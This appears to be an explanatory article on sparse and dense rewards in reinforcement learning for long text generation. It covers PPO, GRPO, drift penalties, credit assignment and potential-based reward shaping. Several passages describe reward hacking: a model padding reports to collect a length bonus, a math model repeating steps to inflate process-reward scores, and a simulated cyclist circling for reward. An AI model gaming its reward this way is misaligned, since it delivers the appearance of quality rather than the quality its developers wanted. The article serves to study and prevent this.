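# Dense and Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Long Text Generation, and the Risks of Hand-Designed Intermediate Rewards

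## How a language model is trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, without showing it a right answer. The system acts, a scorer gives the result a number called the reward, and the training program makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A language model's actions are the words it writes. The scorer rates the text, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal weights. The best-known successes are in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Reports, stories and long answers to open questions are harder because they run to hundreds or thousands of words and have no answer key. The usual procedure also gives the whole text one score at the end, which carries little information about which passages earned it. Designers have therefore tried adding intermediate rewards, for example for an accurate sentence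 or a suitable length, but a model can learn to collect these without writing any better.

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to imitate good responses to instructions. Both stages supply a target for every word. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the model's output, so it can use judgments even when nobody could turn them into an example answer for the model to imitate.

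### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. An episode is one complete text, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

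Text generation differs in two ways from the games and robotics tasks for which researchers developed the reinforcement learning framework. First, each new state is the previous text plus one token, so the only randomness comes from sampling that token. Second, the model's output largely determines how long the episode lasts, which matters a lot when length affects the reward.

Every token can in principle carry a reward $r_t$. In most training runs the reward is zero at every token except the last, where the scorer's verdict on the whole text arrives; this is a sparse reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given token onward:

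$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nearly all language-model training sets it to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. With a single reward at the end of the text, every token then has the same return, whatever the text's length. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the first token's return would be about 37% of that reward in a 1,000-token text and about 5% in a 3,000-token text, so the discount would implicitly favor short texts.

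### From a score to an update

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of methods in use to one line, the policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the model gives to token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient makes this token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets the sign and size of the move, so the token becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The program adds up these moves over all the tokens of many sampled texts.

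The oldest version of the method uses the raw return in place of $A_t$. But suppose every draft scores between 6 and 8 out of 10. Every return is then positive, so every update makes its own draft more likely, and the useful difference between a 6 and an 8 shows up only after many large updates partly cancel. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, removes most of this noise. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one, so trying to raise them all equally has no effect.

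A natural baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the return to expect from the unfinished text if the model carries on in its present manner. The advantage of a token is how much better things look after it than before:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the opening of a story has an expected final score of 0.6, and the next token commits the plot to a contradiction that lowers the expected score to 0.4. That token has an advantage of −0.2, although no reward has arrived yet. Working out which parts of a text caused its reward is called credit assignment. Exact values would solve this problem, but nobody has them, and the two dominant methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

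*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and video games. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each state. In language work this is usually another model of about the same size as the policy. Each token has a one-step prediction error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and its advantage is the sum of the present and later errors, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per token. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage relies on the value model for all rewards after the current token. When $\lambda$ is 1 and there is no discount, the advantage is the actual return minus the predicted return. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved more than, say, 20% in the direction its advantage favors since the model wrote the text,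 that token stops contributing to the update. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, though one very bad result pulled down the second average.

PPO can thus give every token its own advantage even when the only reward comes at the end, provided that the value model is accurate in the middle of the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, identifies this requirement as the weak point, because the value model has little to learn from at earlier tokens when only the last one is scored. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value model. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard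 deviation. Four drafts with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token in a draft gets the same advantage, so a weak paragraph in the best draft is reinforced as strongly as a good one. If all the drafts get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Because of the division, scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same four advantages as in the example, which is a concern when the scorer's ratings of prose are noisy.

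GRPO and similar methods are now the default for language models. Yang and colleagues say this is because sampling several texts from one prompt takes few resources, whereas a full-sized value model needs a great deal of memory. They add that a learned value model still helps with long chains of reasoning, where the group comparison becomes less reliable.

### The penalty for drifting

Most training of this kind began with a further term in the objective, a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Its usual form is

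$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. If that model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trained one gives it 0.5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the token costs about 0.16. Averaged over texts the trained model writes, the sum of the log-ratios is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

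*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, describes the result as a tilt of the starting model toward high-reward responses. In the ideal solution, each text's original probability is multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward, and then rescaled. If one text scores half a point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 150 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by a factor of less than 2 when $\beta = 1$. The penalty therefore keeps the model's output recognisable as prose and close to the kind of text the scorer was trained on. Without the penalty, according to the same work, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the scorer's errors.

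PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that this choice can determine whether training is stable. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The plain log-ratio above was stable as part of the reward. In the loss, its average gradient is zero, so it does not restrain the model, and several runs became unstable. The smoother estimate of the same divergence that GRPO uses was stable in the loss but led to collapse in the reward.

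Some recent training runs have no drift penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many set-ups for reasoning tasks do the same. The case for omitting it seems weaker for essays and stories. The final answer to a mathematics problem can be compared with a known one, but training on writing has to rely on a scorer whose errors the model can find.

### Three meanings of "dense"

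The opposite of a sparse reward is a dense one, but people use "dense" in at least three ways, which causes confusion. In the plain sense, a *dense reward* arrives at many points during the writing instead of once at the end. "Dense" can also refer to how small a unit the scorer looks at, whether a word, a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Sometimes it refers to how many qualities, such as accuracy, relevance and coverage, get their own scores.

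Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, wrote a reward formula in which all three are visible:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Each of the $K$ scorers rates one quality. Scorer $k$ divides the text $y$, written for prompt $x$, into $L_k$ pieces and rates each piece $j$. This rating, multiplied by a weight $w_k$, is added to the reward at token $T_j^k$, where the piece ends. The experiments on long answers used three scorers: one for the relevance of each part of a sentence, one for the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one for the completeness of the whole answer. The last term is the drift penalty. When it is included in the reward, even a run with a single final score has a reward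 signal at every token.

A reward often fits one of the three meanings without fitting the others. In another experiment, on reducing toxic language, Wu and colleagues rewarded the model after every sentence, but each reward was the change in a single quality, toxicity, scored over the whole text so far. (Rewarding changes in a score of the unfinished text is the idea behind potential-based shaping, and it makes the intermediate scores cancel out when the rewards are added up.) By contrast, when a judge applies a checklist of twenty criteria to a finished report, the judge scores twenty qualities, but the model receives only one reward.

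Credit can be dense even when the reward is sparse. PPO with one final score, for example, computes a separate advantage for each token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, sorts methods by the size of the unit that receives credit and, separately, by how they compute that credit. An intermediate reward, meaning any reward for a part of the text or for one separate quality of it, changes what the model is rewarded for, while a better value model changes only how the program divides credit for the same reward.

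### Where the scores come from

Hand-written rules are the source of reward that takes the fewest resources. A short program can count words, check for headings or detect a repeated phrase, and it always scores the same text the same way. However, it can only score features that a program can detect.

Learned scorers, usually called reward models, account for more features of a text. People compare pairs of responses, and a network learns to give the preferred one the higher score, typically by modeling the probability that a person prefers one response as a function of the difference between the two scores. Most reward models score a complete response, but a process reward model scores each step or part, so it needs labels for each step. Long texts are hard to compare reliably. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare outputs that each contained a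 mix of different faults.

The remaining option is to have a language model, called a judge model, evaluate the response. Its written instructions can include a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Changing the criteria requires editing the instructions, whereas a reward model would need new training data. According to Yang and colleagues, judge models are known to favour long responses and responses in certain positions, and to be unreliable on complicated factual matters.

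### Proxies and how a model exploits them

Each of these sources supplies a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$, and uses the term "reward hacking" when training shifts the model toward texts that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$. Many authors also use the term when the proxy rises and the true quality stays the same. The two tend to rise together early in training. Under strong optimisation, they can diverge as the model produces kinds of text that the scorer's training data barely covered.

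Suppose a designer wants fuller reports and adds a shaping term, which is an extra reward meant to steer learning. The term gives 0.1 points for every 100 words. A sound draft of 600 words gets 0.7 from the judge and 0.6 from the bonus, for a total of 1.3. A second draft has the same content plus 400 words that restate it. The judge's score falls to 0.6 because of the repetition, but the bonus rises to 1.0, for a total of 1.6. If these two drafts form a GRPO group, the padded one has an advantage of +1 and the sound one −1. The update then makes every token of the padded draft more likely, including the restatements. After enough rounds the model pads everything, even without any intent to do so.

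Yang and colleagues take cases like this as a warning that each added reward term gives the policy one more thing to exploit. They argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they give the policy fewer things to exploit. This argument is based on principle rather than measurement, and a policy can still exploit a single final score. Wang and colleagues list needless length among the common results of training on learned scorers and AI judges. If the scorer already favors long answers, the policy can raise its score by padding, even without a word-count bonus.

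## Why one reward at the end of a long text teaches slowly

A single final score may leave the policy fewer things to exploit, but learning from it is slow when the text is long. The score does not show which passages were responsible for it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. It also varies for reasons unrelated to any particular passage, so training needs many drafts to average out this noise. If only complete success is rewarded, most drafts may score zero, which leaves the training program no differences in score to learn from.

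Researchers encountered these problems well before today's language models. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a translation system and called a score given at the last step "a very sparse training signal". They also noted that the variance of the simplest estimates grows quickly with the number of steps. Instead of giving one final score, they rewarded changes in the score of the unfinished translation. A report of several thousand tokens has far more steps than a translated sentence.

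### One number for every paragraph

Take a report of $T$ paragraphs and suppose that its reward $R$ is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards, $r_1 + \dots + r_T$. Treat each paragraph $y_t$ as one action, with the prompt and the preceding paragraphs as the state $s_t$. The log-probability of the report is the sum of the log-probabilities of its paragraphs, so the update has one piece per paragraph, and the program multiplies every piece by the same $R$. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, split $R$ into the paragraph's own reward and the rewards of all the others, which they call "cross-segment interference". It helps to split the others again, into those before paragraph $t$ and those after it:

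$$\hat g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{k<t} r_k}_{\text{earlier}} + r_t + \underbrace{\sum_{k>t} r_k}_{\text{later}}\Big)$$

The earlier rewards are pure noise. By the time the model writes paragraph $t$, the earlier paragraphs are already on the page and nothing in paragraph $t$ can change their rewards. Call their sum $c$. Averaged over everything the model might write next, their contribution to the update is

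$$c\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The same reasoning explains why subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the update, and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to a course on reinforcement learning, applies it to past rewards in general. A program can therefore drop the earlier rewards without adding bias, provided that they are recorded separately. When the whole report gets one score, only the total is available. PPO's value model partly solves this problem, since its prediction of the final score from the text so far should already include whatever the earlier paragraphs contributed. GRPO subtracts only the group's average score for the prompt, so a lucky opening raises the advantage of every paragraph that follows it.

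If paragraph 2 defines a term badly, however, paragraphs 5 and 8 may suffer for it. Their low rewards are then evidence against paragraph 2, so "interference" is the wrong word for them. Xu and colleagues still remove these later rewards by training each paragraph only on its own reward. They expect a coherence score to bring the dependence between paragraphs back in. But that score compares a paragraph with the text before it, so a bad definition lowers the score of the paragraph that has to use it, not the one that introduced it. Keeping the later rewards also has a drawback, because they vary with the random sampling of the later paragraphs, and a single draft gives no way to separate that variation from the influence of paragraph 2.

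The argument for dropping earlier rewards also requires that each paragraph's reward depend only on the text up to that point. Real documents break this condition fairly often. For example, if an introduction promises five arguments and the report delivers fewer, a judge who has read to the end may mark the introduction down. The introduction's reward then depends on later text, and dropping it would lose information.

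### How the noise grows

Now give each of ten paragraphs a reward with variance 1. If every pair of paragraphs has the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = T + T(T-1)\rho = 10 + 90\rho$$

| Correlation between paragraphs | Variance of the total | Standard deviation of the total | Correlation of one paragraph's reward with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
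| 0.3 | 37 | 6.1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues expect the correlation to be positive in practice, because general readability or insight raises or lowers many paragraphs together. They treat the last row, where variance grows with the square of the length, as the worst case, which it is for a program that uses the raw total. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so its advantages have the same spread in all three rows. The division does not change the last column. When paragraphs vary independently, one paragraph accounts for a tenth of the variance in the total, or $1/T$ for $T$ paragraphs, as Xu and colleagues also derive.

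So under GRPO the fully correlated case is the mildest of the three, at least for judging quality. A draft with a high total then has ten good paragraphs, so it is right to reinforce them all equally. But a high correlation does not show why the paragraphs scored well together. If the first paragraph sets out a clear thesis and the other nine simply follow from it, all ten receive credit for one good choice. They also receive credit, without having earned it, if the judge happened to be lenient with that draft.

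When paragraph rewards are uncorrelated, the signal can be very weak. Suppose one paragraph in a ten-paragraph report is one standard deviation better than usual. It adds 1 to the total reward, while the other nine together have a standard deviation of 3. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the draft still scores below average about 37% of the time, and the update then makes the good paragraph less likely. This happens about 24% of the time with three paragraphs and about 46% with a hundred. The average update is still in the right direction. But for the noise in that average to fall to half the size of the signal, the program needs about 36 drafts containing a comparable paragraph when the report has ten paragraphs, and about 400 when it has a hundred.

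Removing the earlier rewards would only halve the average noise variance, from 9 to 4.5. The first paragraph would still carry the noise of the other nine, while the last would carry none.

Noise in the score also distorts the updates for some tokens more than others. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which deals with language models that act over many steps, expresses the variance of the update as the variance of the reward signal after subtracting the baseline, multiplied by the squared size of the gradient. The gradient is large for tokens the model gave low probability. The probability of an unusual phrase can therefore rise or fall sharply because of a score that had almost nothing to do with that phrase.

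### When only complete success pays

The examples so far used graded scores, but some rewards are all or nothing, such as one given only if every citation in a report is genuine. Suppose each paragraph independently has a 0.9 probability of passing this test. A ten-paragraph report then succeeds about 35% of the time, and a thirty-paragraph report about 4%. If GRPO samples eight drafts of the longer report, all eight fail in roughly 71% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those prompts. Yet the average failed draft contains more than twenty-six passing paragraphs, so scoring each paragraph separately would provide many passing and failing paragraphs to compare.

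*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that the number of attempts needed to learn from a single final reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In its construction, the reward is the product of $H$ yes-or-no step rewards, so a single failed step makes it zero. The learner works from a fixed set of recorded attempts and has only the final reward for each. To bring its expected shortfall below one eighth, it needs at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and about 268 million for thirty. The problem is otherwise easy, since the result of each action is certain and the recorded attempts cover every individual step well.

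*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a related bound on the number of scored outputs needed. The bound depends on how much rarer good complete outputs are under the starting model than under the ideal one. If they are a thousand times rarer, then in the worst case any method that uses only final rewards needs on the order of a thousand scored outputs.

These are worst cases, and they mostly don't arise when prose is graded on a scale, because a report with one weak section still gets a middling mark. They apply more strongly when one failed requirement sets the whole reward to zero.

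### How many bits a score carries

A single reward at the end of a long text also provides little information per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that in supervised learning, every token has a target, so the information per episode grows with the number of tokens. Policy-gradient training learns only from the advantage, which provides roughly the same number of bits per episode regardless of length. For episodes of thousands of tokens, policy-gradient training therefore gets about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning.

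The argument led to the prediction that LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, would match full training. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. One of the lab's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits if every attempt yields one bit. Even the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters, so it should have had ample room for everything the rewards could teach, and it did match full training. This result fits the argument but does not measure how many bits the rewards provided, and the experiments were on mathematics, with correctness as the reward.

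"One bit" is an approximation. A score on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits. A yes-or-no reward carries a full bit only when half the attempts succeed, and about 0.01 bits when one in a thousand does. None of these limits rises with the length of the text. A 3,000-word report takes about ten times as many tokens to write as a 300-word note, but it still gets only one number. The essay *bits per sample* gives the information gained per unit of computation as samples per unit of computation times bits per sample. Longer texts reduce the first factor without raising the second.

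Ten paragraph scores could supply up to ten times as many bits of information as one score, but only if they vary independently. If they rise and fall together, the extra scores mostly repeat the first.

### Why training on one score works at all

Despite these problems, training with only a final score can produce large gains, at least on short texts. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, trained a small model to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. Before training, none of its continuations were positive. Training with only a final score raised the share to 54%. Adding rewards for individual phrases raised it to 59% and sped up learning.

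The main reason is that a pretrained model already writes competently. Bahdanau and colleagues pretrained their translation system because a randomly initialized one would have earned almost no reward. A modern model starts much further along. Its drafts are mostly sound and differ enough for a judge to rank them, so training only has to make the better ones more likely.

Baselines also remove some of the noise. If each of ten paragraphs earns 7 points on average, the total is about 70, give or take 3. Subtracting the prompt's average, as in *ARCA* (2026), removes the 70 but leaves the variation of about 3, which still mixes each paragraph's effect with those of the other nine.

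Another objection to counting bits is that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post that its author labels speculative, notes that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps, far fewer than a simple count of bits would suggest. The post proposes that most of the information in next-word prediction concerns words that are irrelevant to the task, while all the information in a success signal is about the task. It also accepts that a success signal provides few bits, so the method works only when the desired behavior is close to what the model already does.

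This seems right for tasks with a checkable answer. It is less certain for writing, because the post assumes a perfectly specified reward, and a judge's score for an essay depends partly on the judge. But intermediate rewards have the same problem, since ten more bits of information about headings and word counts don't help a designer who wants better arguments.

### Whether the total is enough in principle

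Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the strongest theoretical case for final scores. They prove that, under standard conditions, learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their method starts from a fixed dataset $\mathcal D$ in which each sequence of steps has only a total reward. It fits a model $\hat r$ of the step rewards by least squares, so that the predicted step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted model's error about a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

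$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models. The coverage $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

The result is surprising because errors can cancel. A model that overrates one step by a point and underrates the next by a point still gets the total right. The proof shows that such errors do show up in the totals when many different routes lead through the same state. If the errors on the routes into a state varied widely, the errors in the totals would too, and the model would fit the data badly.

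In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so two different openings can never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models working token by token, coverage of single steps becomes coverage of whole sequences. Suppose that in each of ten paragraphs the improved policy is twice as likely as the old one to make some good choice. The ratio for the finished report is then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and for thirty paragraphs it passes a billion. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to this ratio, so the theorem still holds but guarantees little. This doesn't show that learning from total rewards is worse than learning from step rewards, because in the worst case step rewards run into the same ratio. Ren and Xie mention that theorists can relax this definition of coverage so that it counts only differences the candidate reward models can detect.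 That might make the theorem useful for writing if what makes a paragraph good depends on features that recur across many reports.

The other assumptions hold to varying degrees for long text. The total must be a sum of step rewards, which is a fair approximation for a report made of separate sections but a poor one for an argument or a plot. The true reward must be among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for literary quality. The data must be fixed in advance, whereas GRPO and PPO keep generating new drafts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data and finds that totals are almost equivalent to step rewards under a similar coverage condition. It also shows that totals can be hard to learn from even when the task is short. In a two-step problem constructed for the paper, learning from totals takes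 exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of features behind the reward grows.

The phrase "up to polynomial factors" also leaves out differences that can be large. For additive rewards in a fixed dataset, Ren and Xie worked out exactly how the number of sequences needed grows with the number of steps, $H$. It grows as $H^4$ when only the total reward is known and as $H^3$ when the reward for each step is known. The gap is therefore a factor of $H$, which is ten for a report divided into ten paragraphs and a thousand for a text of a thousand tokens. A theorist can reasonably call that modest, but it may matter to someone paying for the drafts.

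Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the algorithms used, not from a lack of information in the totals. That is plausible for GRPO, which does not use many scored reports to estimate which kinds of paragraph tend to raise the total. A program that did this in the way the theorem describes would first have to fit a model of paragraph rewards. The policy would then be training on a learned intermediate reward, whose errors it could exploit.

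## Which added rewards leave the best text unchanged

Designers usually add rewards during writing to help the model learn the same goal faster. Many of these rewards also change the goal, so that the text with the highest total reward is no longer the one with the highest final score. A 1999 theorem describes a kind of shaping term that never changes which text is best. It rewards changes in a score of the unfinished text, and a last reward cancels the earlier ones when the text ends.

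### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned a reward during the half of each lap when it was heading toward the goal and received no penalty during the rest.

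Klassen reduces the problem to a short track on which each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent can then earn 1 point per pair of moves by going back and forth, which eventually exceeds the 100 points for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer instead gives successive positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in value to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move loses 4. The pair loses 2 points, the same as before the designer added anything.

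### Why the payments cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be any function that gives each state a number. A shaping term is potential-based if the payment for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding a potential-based shaping term never changes which policies are optimal, even if the potential is a bad guide to the goal. When episodes end, as texts do, the potential must be zero at the end for this to hold. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a shaping term of any other form may make a worse policy optimal.

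The proof takes a few lines. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F} + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

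This is the same equation for the problem with shaping, and $Q^* - \Phi$ solves it. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, so a policy whose expected return is 0.05 below the optimum without shaping is also 0.05 below the optimum with shaping.

For a text, it is easier to see the cancellation by adding up the payments. With no discount, a text that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ earns

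$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every value in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting value $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every draft. The final value $\Phi(s_T)$ depends on the finished text, and would act as an extra final reward if it varied from one text to another. Setting it to zero for all finished texts prevents this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) and calls this the only requirement on the potential when episodes have finite length. The potential must also be set to zero for texts that the program cuts off at the length limit. Otherwise the model could keep the added rewards it had collected by never producing the end marker.

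The shaping term must also use the same discount as the return, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. If training discounts by $\gamma$ but the designer adds the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, every step leaves a remainder proportional to $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$, so the model gets a small extra reward for staying in states with high potential. This mistake should be rare in language-model training, which nearly always sets $\gamma$ to 1.

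### A padded text and a short one

Suppose a judge gives text A, which has 5 paragraphs, a final score of 0.8. Text B pads the same material out to 12 paragraphs and scores 0.5. With a bonus of 0.1 per paragraph, B gets a higher total reward than A, 1.7 to 1.3.

To make the bonus potential-based, the designer sets $\Phi$ to 0.1 times the number of paragraphs so far, and to zero once the text has ended. The model still receives 0.1 for completing each paragraph, but it now loses 0.5 in text A and 1.2 in text B when it produces the end marker.

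| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 | 12 |
| Final score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Payments for paragraphs | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Total with the plain bonus | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Payment at the end marker | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Total with potential-based payments | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The charge for ending does not encourage the model to keep writing. After five paragraphs, stopping brings a final score of 0.8 minus a charge of 0.5, or 0.3 from that point on. Continuing to twelve brings 0.7 for the seven extra paragraphs plus a final score of 0.5, minus a charge of 1.2, or 0. Stopping is better by 0.3, which is also the gap between the two final scores.

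The plain bonus already rewarded a change in potential, since each new paragraph raises the count by one. The two schemes differ only in the reward added at the end. Without discounting, any added reward in text generation can be written as a change in potential, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state and a designer can define $\Phi$ as the total reward added so far. A text never returns to an earlier state, so the equivalent of riding a bicycle in circles is adding paragraphs. Rewarding changes in potential therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the best text stays the same. To guarantee that, the added rewards must sum to the same total for every finished text on a given prompt. If two texts get different totals, then for some final scores the worse text gets the higher overall reward.

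Padding of this kind has occurred in practice. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model solving mathematics problems could earn very high returns from a process reward model by repeating unnecessary steps. One of the paper's remedies pays the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, which puts an upper bound on the return however many steps the model writes. This is weaker than giving every solution the same extra total, but it does stop repetition from paying without limit. (Yang and colleagues describe another remedy, which replaces the sum of later rewards with their minimum.)

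A one-time bonus is safer than a repeated one, but the theorem doesn't cover it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses for every step can favor long episodes and late endings, and that a single bonus for a milestone avoids this buildup but can still change which episode ranks higher. For example, a report that earns 0.2 for having a conclusion can score higher than a better report that doesn't need one.

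### Schemes that keep the final payment

Some designers deliberately omit the final adjustment that would cancel the reward for partial progress. *Tev* (2026) trains agents on long tasks with a potential that measures progress and equals 1 exactly when the final check passes. Failed attempts keep their reward for partial progress, so the training program can rank them, which helps when every attempt in a group fails. This gives up the theorem's guarantee, but any attempt that passes still outscores any that fails. The compromise seems reasonable if the final check is reliable. It is harder to defend for essays, where there is no clear pass mark and a draft that collects partial credit could outscore a better one.

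Other papers claim more than the theorem proves. *Learning to Present* (2026) trains a model to make slide presentations over 20 to 35 turns. Each turn earns the change in a quality score plus a separate reward for the action taken, and the paper describes the formula as potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policy. If the goal is the final quality score, the changes in quality add up to it, apart from a constant. The action rewards do not cancel, however, so the guarantee does not cover them.

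*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) states an invariance theorem for intermediate rewards that add up to a bonus for the finished response. Such a bonus is a second reward added to the original. When the original reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a small bonus can leave every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. The bonus still determines which correct answer scores highest, and when prose is given graded scores, it could reverse the order of two responses whose scores are close.

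### Two early tests on text

Researchers tested rewards of this kind on generated text well before today's models, but only on short outputs. Bahdanau and colleagues rewarded their translation system after each word with the change in BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. They set the potential of an unfinished translation to its BLEU score and that of a finished one to zero, so the rewards for a whole translation added up to its final BLEU score.

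On German-to-English translation, the best validation score in the first ten passes through the data was 23.16 with shaping and 22.61 without. On the training data, the scores were 33.73 and 32.74. Bahdanau and colleagues call the gain moderate but do not report how much the scores vary between runs. Other parts of the method mattered far more. Without temporal-difference learning, which trains the value model partly on its own later predictions, the validation score fell to 16.36.

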